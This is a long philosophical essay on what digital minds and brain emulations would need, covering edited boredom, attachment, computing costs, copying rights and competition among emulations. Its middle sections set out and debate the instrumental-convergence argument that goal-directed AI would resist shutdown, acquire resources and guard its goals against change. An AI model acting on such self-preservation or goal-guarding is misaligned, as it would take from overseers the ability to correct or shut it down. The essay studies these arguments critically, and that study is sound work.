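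John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures, such as good food and music, can be repeated indefinitely if people leave enough time between them. This weakens the first half of the dilemma, but Fischer was writing about ordinary humans, and a digital person would have further options. Alexander points out that the method that lets the surgeon skip sleep would also work for holidays. If an employer saved an emulation at the end of a holiday, he could start her from that copy any number of times, and she would never tire of having just been away. She could also delete her memory of a favourite symphony and hear it as if for the first time, though she would lose everything she had learned from earlier hearings.

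Engineers could also remove boredom itself. If Makropulos had been an emulation, they might have restored her delight in singing and let her carry on. Against this kind of solution, Williams argued that people who aren't bored may not be noticing or thinking enough, though he accepted that people are sometimes bored because they aren't paying enough attention. A singer who found her ten-thousandth performance as fresh as her first might have stopped noticing that it was the same performance.

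Hanson worried in Extropy that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, emulations might go mad in some unknown way or become steadily less able to learn. If they became less able to learn, curing boredom would leave an old emulation eager for new things but unable to learn them.

### Enjoying one act for ever

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a digital man named Peer edits his own mind to change what he is enthusiastic about. For a time his great passion is making table legs on a lathe, and he is completely content to make one after another. Most readers feel something has gone wrong with his life, even though he enjoys it more than they enjoy theirs.

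If such a man remembers the legs he has made, he may keep getting better at making them, so he can still grow in that way. But he has lost any reason to turn his attention elsewhere. A friend's invitation, or news of a fault in his server, would have to compete with a pleasure that never fades. Boredom regularly weakens a person's interest in whatever she is doing, which makes her more likely to notice other people and projects.

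If he forgets instead, he might live in an exact loop. If his state and inputs return to what they were when he picked up the first piece of wood, the afternoon repeats with all the same thoughts, and he can't tell the first time from the millionth. It is hard to say what he would gain from the second time. Metzinger raises a similar doubt about the afterlife he describes, since many good moments depend on novelty or surprise. A loop keeps the surprise only because the man has forgotten what is coming.

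Someone could arrive at such a life gradually. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a person having a bad day who edits her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems a little less unappealing, so she makes another small change, and eventually she is perfectly satisfied and does nothing beyond what survival requires. People often stop partway through a series of small changes, but here each edit also changes the person who decides on the next one. She could protect herself by limiting the edit to one activity and setting a time limit. For example, a pianist might switch off boredom for an hour of scales and let it return afterwards.

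### Reputation and the wandering mind

Boredom at work often leads to daydreaming, much of it about other people. In *How Human Are Meditators?*, Hanson considers what would happen if employers could remove daydreaming from emulations. The obvious target is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people rest or let their minds wander and less active when they concentrate on something outside themselves. The network is involved in thinking about oneself, remembering one's past, imagining one's future, and working out what others think and feel.

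Hanson and Kevin Simler, his co-author on *The Elephant in the Brain*, have argued that humans developed such large brains partly to manage their reputations. Their ancestors had to track how others saw them, watch for accusations of rule-breaking, and prepare flattering accounts of their own motives. It made sense to do this in spare moments. An emulation might do her job just as well while spending much less time on her reputation.

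Many people would regard an emulation with a reduced default network as an empty shell, yet people admire experienced meditators for trying to quiet the same network. Hanson doesn't see how the edited workers could have both lost most of their human value and reached one of humanity's highest spiritual ideals, and he asks which they have done.

His evidence comes from *Waking Up*, Sam Harris's book on meditation, which reports that people's minds wander 46.9 per cent of the time and that they are less happy when this happens, even if their thoughts are pleasant. The figure is from a 2010 study by Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert, who used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments how they felt, what they were doing, and whether they were thinking about something else. Harris slightly overstates the result. People whose minds had wandered to something pleasant were about as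 happy as those who were concentrating, and only neutral or unpleasant thoughts went with lower happiness.

Other researchers have found lower rates of mind-wandering. Michael Kane and colleagues found about 30 per cent among students in 2007, and Paul Seli and colleagues showed in 2018 that the rate depends on which answers people can choose from. It is also uncertain whether mind-wandering causes unhappiness. Killingsworth and Gilbert found signs that wandering thoughts came first, but when Giulia Poerio and colleagues examined the order in 2013, sadness tended to come first. Stopping an emulation from daydreaming might therefore not make it any less unhappy.

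Brain scans offer suggestive but limited evidence. In 2011 Judson Brewer and colleagues scanned a dozen experienced meditators and about as many beginners, and found less activity in the main parts of the default mode network in the experienced group during three kinds of meditation. In 2015 Kathleen Garrison, Brewer and colleagues found a similar difference in a larger group when they compared meditation with another mental task instead of with rest. Neither study assigned people at random to years of meditation, so the experienced meditators may have been unusual before they began.

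Even if meditation quiets the network, the effect is temporary. Harris describes meditation as a way to stop suffering "if only for a few moments at a time". After meditating for an hour, a woman can still remember her sister's birthday, notice that a colleague is upset, and plan her week. An emulation with a permanent cut to the network might be unable to do any of these things. One reader of Hanson's post objected that the network is not an evolutionary mistake and that an active, creative person needs a well-trained one.

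Some patients have permanently lost part of the network through damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In 2016, Elena Bertossi and Elisa Ciaramelli found that these patients reported less mind-wandering than other people, and that their thoughts strayed to the future less often. Damasio's patients, who made such bad decisions, had damage to the same region. Brain damage is much cruder than careful editing, so it can't show that every permanent reduction would have these effects. But these patients are better evidence than the meditators of what an employer might get from such a reduction.

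Hanson's dilemma is real only if the network's functions have to go together. Brooding over an awkward remark is different from realising that it hurt somebody. Loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise goodwill towards others, was among the kinds that reduced the network's activity in Brewer's scans, so concern for others may not require the network to be fully active. Ideally, engineers would reduce the brooding and keep the concern, but nobody yet knows how to separate them.

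An emulation would still need a good reputation, perhaps even more than humans do, because her copies would share it. Alexander imagines records of how often one person's copies agree to date another person's copies, and similar records could show how often they finish a job or betray a confidence. Worrying about what people think of her would then be of little use, since she could look it up, but she couldn't learn from the records how to repair a friendship.

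### Love and loneliness

An emulation copied from a married woman could lose the husband she still loves without anybody dying or leaving. In Extropy, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who agrees to let someone make a copy of her. He supposes that the original keeps her job, possessions and spouse, while the copy starts from scratch.

Attachment, the drive that keeps people close to particular others, helped infants stay near their carers and couples stay together long enough to raise children. Loneliness signals that this closeness is missing, and it hurts because being alone was dangerous. The copied lawyer's longing for her husband no longer protects her from anything, so she might reasonably ask engineers to dull it, but this could be difficult. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues produced voles with no working receptor for the hormone oxytocin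 that still paired up. Biologists had thought that pairing depended on this receptor, because drugs that blocked it stopped the voles from bonding.

Someone whose feelings of attachment had been dulled could still have worthwhile relationships. Any good company can relieve loneliness, but caring about a friend means caring how that particular person's life goes. A woman who never felt lonely could still visit her friend in hospital because the friend would be glad to see her.

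In one of Alexander's stories, a man finds relief from loneliness without the company of the woman he misses. His job requires him to run at 10,000 times human speed, while the woman he loves runs at 100 times, so he lives through 100 days for every one of hers. She lets him have a copy of her, and he pays to run it at his own speed when he is lonely. The copy relieves his loneliness as well as the original could, but the original woman is still singing in her nightclub and has no part in these evenings. The copy also remembers falling in love with him, and has her own interest in what happens when he goes back to work.

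Attachment also stops people from constantly comparing their partners with the alternatives. Alexander quotes Hanson's prediction that, minute for minute, a relationship between equals should be worth at least about half as much as one with the best "open source" lover. This is presumably because equals each pay for their own computing, while someone who runs an open source lover pays for two minds and so can afford only half as many minutes. By this reasoning, a wife does better to stay with her husband as long as a minute with him is worth at least half as much as a minute with the lover. A wife who is attached to her husband doesn't make this calculation. If she removed the attachment, she might still judge him worth staying with, but he would have reason to worry whenever somebody released a better lover.

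## The needs that would remain

A digital woman who had removed her hunger, fear of death and loneliness would still have to pay for her server. She might overlook her other needs because she may feel nothing when they go unmet. Asking what each need depends on can help identify them. Some needs come from running on a machine, and every digital mind has these. Others depend on having goals, being easy to copy and edit, or living among other people, and designers could build a mind without one or more of these features.

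### Running on a machine

Moravec calls memory space and computing cycles the "essentials of life" for minds that live in computers. Memory stores the mind's present state, and processing turns that state into the next one. A paused mind needs only the memory. Moravec points out that a mind in passive storage might experience a thousand years as no time. If somebody erased the storage, however, processing could not bring it back.

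Processing takes energy, and hardware wears out. An emulation who hopes to live for centuries will outlast many computers, so she needs someone or a reliable machine to replace parts and move her to new equipment.

Her data also needs protection. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects advanced AI systems to store their data redundantly, check it for errors and spread it across different places, because most damage is local. Suppose an emulation keeps three copies of a memory, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage between checks. As long as two copies still match, she can use them to repair the third. The chance of damage to at least two is

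3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. She pays for three times the storage, and the sum assumes that the copies fail independently, which they won't if they share a building and it burns down. Nor does redundancy help if an intruder changes all three copies in the same way. The copies would still match, and the check would find nothing wrong.

A copied human needs varied sensory input as well, though a mind built from scratch might not.

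### What slowing down saves

An emulation who can't afford much processing can run more slowly. In Alexander's *Book Review*, running at full speed costs $100 a year, so an emulation with $10 in savings can run at a thousandth of that speed on her yearly interest of 10 cents.

This doesn't make her life any cheaper to live. If s is her speed as a fraction of normal, she pays 100s dollars per calendar year and experiences s years of life in that time. Each year she experiences therefore costs

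100s/s = $100,

whatever her speed. At a thousandth of normal speed, that year takes 1,000 calendar years, at 10 cents each.

She gains from slowing down only because her savings earn interest while she waits. At full speed, her $10 would buy about 36 days, and then she would have nothing. At a thousandth of the speed, those 36 days of experience would take a century, and she would still have her $10 at the end. An emulation who lived on wages and had no savings would gain nothing, because she would also do a thousandth of the work. Waiting could also help her if hardware became cheaper in the meantime.

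The example leaves out the cost of memory, which doesn't fall when she slows down. If storing her costs 2 cents a year, she has 8 cents left for processing, which buys 0.08% of full speed. A year of experience then takes 1,250 calendar years and costs $125. If storage cost 10 cents a year, it would use up all her interest, and she could be stored indefinitely but never think.

Running very fast also costs more. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first, then more steeply as hardware approaches its limits. A year of experience would therefore be cheapest at an intermediate speed, where storage is a small part of the cost and the hardware isn't near its limits.

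### Having goals

Wanting something gives a mind other needs, whatever it runs on. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals.

Steve Omohundro's usual example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. It can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no fear of death. It could play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. If its owner made it value draughts as well, it would spend less time on chess, so its present goal gives it a reason to resist the change.

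The argument can be set out in steps:

1. An agent has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It can predict what would happen to the goal if it stopped running, ran short of resources or came to want something else.
3. For almost any goal, it will achieve more if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps the goal.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs these advantages.
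5. So it will try to keep running, gain resources and protect the goal.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because the agent will act on them unless something counteracts them. They differ from thirst in that the robot has to work out that it needs electricity, while a person feels thirsty without any reasoning.

The first step assumes an agent with consistent preferences. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could pay for one journey after another and end up where she started. He argues that competitors exploit such inconsistencies, and that a mind able to redesign itself would remove them first. People live with many inconsistent preferences, so the pressure to remove them can't be overwhelming. A faithful emulation of a person would start with all of that person's inconsistencies.

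### When survival doesn't matter to a goal

An agent's reason to survive depends on how much its survival raises the chance that its goals are achieved. If that chance is p for a given goal when the agent keeps running and q when it stops, survival adds p − q. Suppose an emulation is working on a vaccine that has a 60 per cent chance of success with her and 50 per cent if her colleagues carry on alone. Her survival adds only 10 percentage points. If she wants to see her daughter graduate, nobody can do it for her, so q is zero and her survival matters much more.

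A digital mind's survival sometimes makes no difference to whether its goal is achieved. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. After the button is pressed, the mind's survival adds nothing, except perhaps a chance to check that it was pressed. They also imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. This mind has never had any reason to survive, because there are already more than fourteen.

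A goal can also be easier to achieve if the agent stops running. A mind built to examine confidential files and leave no record of them might have to delete itself, and Metzinger's imagined superintelligence might end its existence for moral reasons. In these cases q is greater than p, so the reasoning that leads the chess robot to protect itself would lead these minds to shut themselves down.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what to expect of a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that it would be somewhat more likely than chance to make choices that leave less to luck, and to avoid having its desires changed. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Gallow would give no better than even odds that it would choose to promote its own survival. Gallow explains in an online comment that the agent's desires can concern worlds where it died young or never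 existed. People can wish they had never been born, and he sees no reason why an artificial agent couldn't.

This is a good objection to the claim that nearly every possible mind needs to survive. It is less relevant to the minds people would make, whose desires would not be random. Most of what an emulated woman wants, such as finishing her novel or spending time with her husband, requires her to survive. *The Veto Variable* makes a similar point about any goal that takes time to carry out. If an agent has to keep working on something until Friday, a shutdown on Wednesday sets it back, whether or not goals in general require survival.

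### Needing something without pursuing it

An agent might not pursue survival and resources even if they would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The fourth step in Omohundro's argument holds only if an agent has no scruples strong enough to stop it. Omohundro accepts that scruples could stop an agent, and recommends building such concerns into AI systems.

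Thorstad argues against predictions that AI systems would seize power over humanity. Whether an agent would act on its reasons matters a great deal for those predictions, but less for deciding what a digital person needs. For example, a digital person who would rather lose her server than steal money for the bill still needs the server.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that surviving may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of its goals taken together. Suppose an emulation wants to finish her novel but also wants her sister to have enough computing time, and there is only enough for one of them. She needs to keep running to finish the novel, but her goals taken together may not require it.

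### Keeping the same goals

Omohundro thinks most agents would protect their goals above all else. In his talk, he imagines that someone persuades a book-loving agent to burn books. The agent would then spend the rest of its existence working against what it had once wanted.

He allows for some exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its goals that it expected never to use, if storing that part took a lot of resources. It might add a desire to punish anyone who harmed it, so that others would believe its threats. He also mentions an odder case in which an agent's only goal is to have a particular goal written in its own memory, so it succeeds by changing what is written there. In his later article, he adds that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. Similarly, an emulation who was behind on her server bill might agree to love a brand of virtual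 furniture to avoid being deleted.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler reject the general claim that it is irrational for an agent to abandon its goal. They argue that an agent that does so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it still has. A woman who wants to become a concert pianist should practise for as long as she wants that. Once she stops wanting it, she no longer has a goal that practising would serve, so abandoning the goal isn't irrational.

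They seem to be right about goals that fade, but their view is harder to accept when someone chooses the change. If the woman presses a button that deletes her love of the piano, she still wants to be a pianist as she presses it, and she can foresee that she will stop practising. She might have a good reason, such as wanting more time for her children, but then another of her goals justifies the edit.

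An emulation needs protection against changes to her desires that somebody else makes without her agreement, or that she makes hastily and afterwards has no wish to undo. She doesn't need protection against ordinary changes, such as taking up pottery and losing interest in chess. People change what they want all the time and don't usually regard this as an injury.

### Being easy to copy and edit

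Humans need protection from unwanted editing too, but their bodies provide much of it. Nobody can duplicate a living person, search her memories for a password or delete her fondness for her brother. An emulation would need another source of protection.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that someone could create, imprison, copy, manipulate or kill digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. They suggest that society may need services like those that protect children from abuse. *Digital Minds*, an article on research priorities, gives a similar list and adds surveillance, deception and coercion.

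**Copies.** An emulated lawyer could lose her living if a thief copied her and sold the copies' advice at half her price. The copies would be worse off than she is, since they would wake up as the thief's property. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

She also needs limits on how often other people copy themselves. Suppose a city shares $1 million a year equally among 1,000 digital residents, so each gets $1,000. If one resident makes 9,000 copies of himself, everyone's share falls to $100, and his copies can outvote the rest of the city. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who want to make copies might have to deposit enough money to support them, wait for a permit, or share one vote with their copies. Such rules would also limit her control over her own copying.

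Because an edited person may be a poor judge of the edit, Bostrom and Shulman propose letting an earlier saved version decide. An emulation could save herself on Monday, make the edit on Tuesday, and wake the saved version on Friday to review how the edited version has behaved and veto the change if she disapproves. This is better than asking only the edited version, but somebody has to choose what evidence the saved version sees. The edited version may also object strongly to losing the days since Monday, and it isn't obvious that the saved version's decision should stand.

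**Speed.** An emulation would need a say in how fast she runs, even if the server's owner never touched her memories. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the time a digital mind experiences is proportional to the speed of its computer. By doubling her speed, the owner could make one day of tedious work last two days for her. If he left her alone in an empty virtual room for eight hours at a thousand times normal speed, she would experience 333 days there. He could also slow her down so much that her children grew up during what felt to her like one afternoon.

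**Deletion.** Shulman and Bostrom expect that people could immediately replace a deleted digital mind with a fully grown mind of the newest edition. An employer who loses an experienced human worker has to find and train another, which gives him some reason to look after the one he has. The owner of an emulation might have no such reason, so the emulation needs rules about who may delete her and when.

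**Privacy.** Someone who stole a copy of her could try a thousand sales pitches on it, restoring it to its original state after each one, and then use the most effective pitch on her. Bostrom and Shulman warn that such experiments could reveal weaknesses shared by every copy of the same person. Being careful about what she told people wouldn't be enough to protect her.

But too much privacy would let people mistreat the minds on their own computers without being caught. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital inspector who sees everything, reports only whether there has been a crime, and then discards her memory of the visit. Both sides could check her program beforehand. This might work well if she had really consented to losing those memories and no one had tampered with her.

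**Legal standing.** Most of these protections do little unless somebody can enforce them. An emulation who couldn't own anything, sign a contract or go to court would have to rely on her server owner's goodwill. Even with legal standing, her consent wouldn't always protect her, because the people who designed or edited her could have made sure she would agree. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think informed consent is necessary for putting a capable digital mind to work, but not reliably sufficient.

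*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that in some of these proposals, Bostrom and Shulman seem to be adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds that its concepts may not fit. The objection is fair for some minds built from scratch. A program that ran as thousands of interchangeable processes, and cared only that the work got done, would have little need for a right not to be copied. But an emulated woman would still be attached to one husband, one set of memories and one future, so rules that started from human rights would roughly suit her.

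### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

An emulation could have a secure server and good legal representation and still be miserable. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to do well psychologically. Autonomy means acting willingly, in a way one agrees with, and it is compatible with depending on others. Competence means being effective at what one does. Relatedness means caring about other people and having them care in return.

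Deci's early experiments concerned autonomy. In 1971 he gave 24 students a block puzzle in three sessions and watched what they did when he left them alone for a few minutes with the puzzle and some magazines. In the second session he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. When the payment stopped, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzle than they had at the start, while the unpaid students didn't lose interest. Deci concluded that the money had made the puzzle feel like something they did for somebody else. With so few students, the result could easily have been chance. In 1999 Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner combined 128 experiments and again found that expected rewards tended to reduce interest, although other psychologists disputed how general the effect was.

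Those experiments measured interest in puzzles. The theory's evidence about how well people's lives go comes mostly from questionnaires. In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who reported more autonomy, competence and relatedness also reported greater well-being, even if they said they didn't especially want more of these things. This suggests that people can need autonomy without feeling any drive towards it, much as sailors needed vitamin C.

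The survey can't show whether meeting these needs makes people happier, since cheerful people may rate their freedom and friendships more highly. A diary study by Harry Reis and colleagues in 2000 is slightly better evidence, because it compared 76 students with themselves over two weeks. They felt better on days when they reported more autonomy, competence and relatedness, but a good mood could have affected their answers on those days too.

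All this evidence comes from humans. It should apply to a faithful emulation, which works the way a human brain does. Whether it applies to a mind built from scratch depends on which parts of each need come from being human rather than from being an agent.

Any agent with goals would share part of the human need for autonomy. A mind that wants to cure a disease can't do so if somebody else decides everything it does, unless that person happens to want the same thing. But humans also mind being made to do what they would have chosen anyway. A woman who had planned to visit her mother on Sunday may resent being ordered to go. This resentment probably evolved among people who risked exploitation by their neighbours, and a digital mind might be built without it. If its strongest wish was to follow instructions, an order wouldn't frustrate that wish. *Digital Minds* nonetheless suggests that creating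 sophisticated conscious beings as willing servants might be a kind of moral tragedy, even if they consented enthusiastically.

The need for competence also has a part that would remain and a part that could be removed. Any agent has to affect whatever its goals concern, and a reasoning agent also has to find out whether it is succeeding, so it needs accurate information and some defence against deception. But it doesn't need to enjoy being good at anything. Suppose an emulated translator wants readers to have books and also takes pride in finding the right word. A program that translates every book perfectly would give readers the books but take away her chance to find the right word, which a mind built only to supply translations would not miss.

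The case for relatedness as a universal need is the weakest, since people probably came to need each other's affection because being alone was dangerous for their ancestors. A digital mind would often need others too, to maintain its hardware or trade with it. But it could replace one reliable repair company with another and lose nothing, whereas a woman who lost her oldest friend wouldn't be satisfied with an equally pleasant stranger. A mind that wanted to prove theorems and had a secure supply of power and parts might not need anyone.

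The table lists each need, where it comes from, and the kind of mind that would lack it.

| Need | Source | Kind of mind that would lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Running on a machine | None, since erasing its state ends it |
| Processing time | Running on a machine | A paused mind, until somebody restarts it |
| Energy and repair | Running on a machine | None in the long run, though a mind in storage needs much less energy |
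| Protection from data corruption | Running on a machine | A copy made for a task so short that errors have no time to build up |
| Varied sensory input | Having a human brain | A mind built to work directly on data |
| Continued existence | Having goals | A mind whose goal is complete, needs no help from it, or calls for its own end |
| More resources | Having goals | A mind with a cheap goal and enough to achieve it |
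| Protection of its goals | Having goals | A mind whose goals don't depend on what it will want later |
| Control over copies, edits, speed and deletion | Being easy to copy and edit | A mind whose goals do not depend on what happens to any particular copy |
| Privacy of mental contents | Being easy to copy and edit | A mind that nobody else can reach, or that nobody could exploit by reading it |
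| Legal standing | Depending on others who could mistreat it | A mind that lives alone on hardware it controls |
| Autonomy | Partly having goals, partly human psychology | A mind that wants above all to follow instructions |
| Competence | Partly having goals, partly human psychology | A mind whose goals are already met and that takes no pride in skill |
| Relatedness | Mostly human psychology | A solitary mind with secure hardware and no attachment to anyone |

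## What competition among digital workers would remove

An emulation might want to keep her friendships, sense of humour and free time, and have no technical reason to give them up. She could still lose them if she had to compete for work with minds that didn't have them. Moravec made this kind of argument about simulated bodies. Bostrom (2004) applies similar reasoning in *The Future of Human Evolution* to nearly everything that makes a life worth living, including consciousness.

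### From fast copying to low wages

Bostrom was arguing against the hope that evolution, having produced conscious and intelligent creatures so far, will go on producing better ones. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers can grow faster than the economy.
2. Unless somebody limits copying, income per mind will fall until it barely covers the cost of running.
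3. Minds that spend less on anything unproductive can then afford more copies, which share their habits.
4. Consciousness, or doing things for their own sake, may be unproductive in such an economy.
5. If so, minds with these traits will become a smaller and smaller part of the population, and may die out.

Bostrom calls minds that keep both traits eudaemonic agents, after a Greek word for living well.

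Human incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom thinks this depends on children taking about fifteen years to mature and on few people wanting as many descendants as possible. If more men wanted that, sperm banks would have many more donors. The Hutterites, a religious group that rejects contraception, have averaged nine children per woman, which suggests that attitudes strongly affect birth rates. Copies of an emulation would be adults from the start. If the population doubled every week and the economy every four weeks, income per head would fall to an eighth of its original level after four weeks and a sixty-fourth after eight. A government that promised every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

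Hanson also expects low wages, because employers could copy their best workers as often as they liked. He estimates that once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Bostrom thinks there is no strong reason to believe or reject it, and that this uncertainty is enough to make confidence about the future unreasonable.

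### Contracting out and working without rest

Bostrom describes two ways the fourth step could happen. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an emulation's faculties and connect them to parts of other minds. An emulation stops doing her own arithmetic because a specialist company does it better. She then hires a language module to put her thoughts into words and an executive module to read her goals and manage her life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so unusual ones lose business. An emulation who insists on thinking for herself, like someone who knits her own cardigans, can't compete with those who buy what they need. Eventually there may be a rich and busy economy in which nobody is conscious.

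*Technology will destroy human nature* compares this to an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. In 1967 he put viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over, and after 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Spiegelman's RNA only had to multiply, but a digital worker would also have to do something that customers will pay for, so it would keep whatever faculties the job required.

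Bostrom accepts that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, in which case the most efficient package could be about as complex as a human mind. Companies similarly employ people for some tasks instead of buying everything from outside, partly because finding suppliers and agreeing terms costs money. An emulation might keep the faculties she used every minute and hire someone else to do her tax return. But Bostrom argues that nobody has shown that the most efficient package would be a human mind, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

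In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. Bostrom imagines that the most profitable work is non-stop drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, so the minds that multiply are those that never pause to joke, dance or see their friends. This scenario would require much less neuroscience than the other, because employers might find people who already live almost like this.

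### Dying out or becoming a minority

Eudaemonic agents could lose this competition by running out of resources and dying out. They could also survive, perhaps in growing numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking. Suppose there are 90 emulations who take time off, and their numbers grow by 8 per cent a year. Another 10 never take time off, and their numbers grow by 10 per cent. After n years, the two groups number

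90 × 1.08^n and 10 × 1.10^n.

The two groups are about equal in size after 120 years. After 240 years, those who take time off are only a tenth of the population, although their number has grown about 100 million-fold. If the servers had room for only 100 emulations, the shares could change in the same way, but the number who take time off would fall from 90 to 10 and then towards zero.

Bostrom considers it a disaster even if the leisured group survives, because the others would use up space, energy and matter that could have supported better lives. This judgement is harder to share than alarm about extinction, since 9 billion contented emulations seem to have good lives. He also accepts that the leisured group might benefit from the others' work if it increased total wealth enough. But he doubts that the group could protect its property for ever from more powerful neighbours, and if he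 is right, it may first become a minority and later die out.

### Art and play as signals

Humans put a lot of effort into things with no obvious use, such as poetry, parties and sport. One evolutionary explanation is that these are signals of quality that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. If digital minds also had to show others how capable they were, art and play might be worth the resources they use.

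Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that extravagant displays would survive among digital minds. Many such displays evolved to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves don't need mates to reproduce. There may also be less wasteful ways to prove one's quality. A bank judges a loan applicant by his accounts more than his watch, and an auditor might be able to inspect a digital mind directly. Even if extravagant displays did survive, they might not be worth having. Rival chiefs among the Kwakiutl people of north-western America, for example, destroyed large amounts of their own wealth at ceremonies.

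Hanson makes the less bleak prediction that emulations would still show off, though less than humans do, because they would be poorer and know one another better. Groups of copies would pay for a young member to do something impressive, and thousands of older copies could then boast about it. Some art would continue this way, but for most copies, music might become something that one of them once did.

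### How far employers could change a mind

Hanson agrees with Bostrom about low wages but not about what the first emulations would become. Engineers who could make only a limited set of tweaks to a brain could not take it apart and sell the pieces. In *How Human Are Meditators?*, he expects substantial modifications to become possible only later. The era he describes in his book lasts just a year or two on the calendar, though its fastest inhabitants live through millennia. Mindless Outsourcers could therefore still appear after that era.

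It is a weaker answer to the scenario of endless work, because employers can choose whom to copy. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people. Compared with people today, they would tend to be smarter, more conscientious, more agreeable, less neurotic, more religious, more often married and more inclined to get up early. They would still be recognisably human, because choosing among existing people cannot produce a mind outside the human range, and they could love their spouses as well as their jobs.

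Competition might remove parts of human psychology if employers both selected workers and altered them. An employer could make 1,000 copies of a good worker, alter each one slightly, keep the most productive, and repeat the process with that copy. Breeders turned wolves into lapdogs by a similar method without knowing any genetics. Alexander's *Book Review* points out that emulations would make this kind of trial easy, because researchers could test a change on thousands of copies and reload any it harmed.

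Alexander's main worry is about attention. Stimulants such as Adderall already help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and bad for the body. An emulation has no living body to harm, and engineers could apply the effect to only one part of her brain. He fears that employers would keep every worker permanently drugged in this way so that her mind could never drift. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an emulation who drafts contracts and begins to wonder about philosophy. In Alexander's version, her employers would respond to the daydreaming by increasing her dose instead of deleting her.

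Employers might also control the parts of the brain that produce reward, so that a worker would feel pleasure only when her boss chose. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, since a slave can at least wish to be somewhere else. Hanson expects the rule of law to protect most emulations, but Alexander replies that if 99 per cent of people found such a job horrifying, employers could copy the 1 per cent who didn't mind.

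Employers would have some reason not to remove mind-wandering from their digital workers. Those who wanted ideas might do better to keep it, and even a contract lawyer may need to stop and wonder what could go wrong. Employers would lose less by removing it from workers who do routine tasks.

Alexander sees tweaked emulations as a step towards what he calls an Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and finally its chief executive with software because each change increases profits. If its customers and shareholders are automated companies too, the whole economy can grow without anyone benefiting. Once emulations can think only about their current task, he says he sees almost no interesting difference between their world and the Ascended Economy.

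### Whether the best worker would be happy

A mind with no thoughts outside its job might still enjoy the job. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging whether it would by imagining how we would feel in its place. Owners could adjust the worker's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. If they wanted only profit, the worker's happiness would depend on which mood made it most productive.

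People today are fairly happy on average, rating their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys. Bostrom doubts we can infer from this that moderate happiness helps human minds to function and would help emulations too, because what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help an emulation in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may have spread because it showed other people that one was healthy and popular, in which case humans could be happier than their work requires. An anxious or sullen worker might make fewer mistakes.

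He compares the worst case to running on a steep treadmill whose display shows that the next break is 49 years away and will also be the runner's death. But he thinks it quite possible that the best mood for most jobs is joyful eagerness. Emulations could also work in beautiful surroundings, free of illness and noise. He suggests making sure somebody could intervene if their lives became very bad, and perhaps giving them a way to end their existence.

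Bostrom thinks pleasure and pain might disappear in the longer run, because a mind built from scratch could have a motivation system that works better than either. If owners designed a system that simply calculated how much each outcome was worth, they would have no use for a worker's happiness or unhappiness.

### Dread as an incentive

A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, worries that competition would strengthen some bad feelings instead of removing them. If three people are almost equally good at a job, employers will make the most copies of whichever one works hardest, and that may be the one most terrified of being deleted. An emulation who knows that a better worker could replace her at any moment might give up every pleasure to stay ahead. The commenter adds that dread would take little computing power to simulate, so removing it would save little. Love of the work would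 spread in the same way, but it wouldn't necessarily replace the dread.

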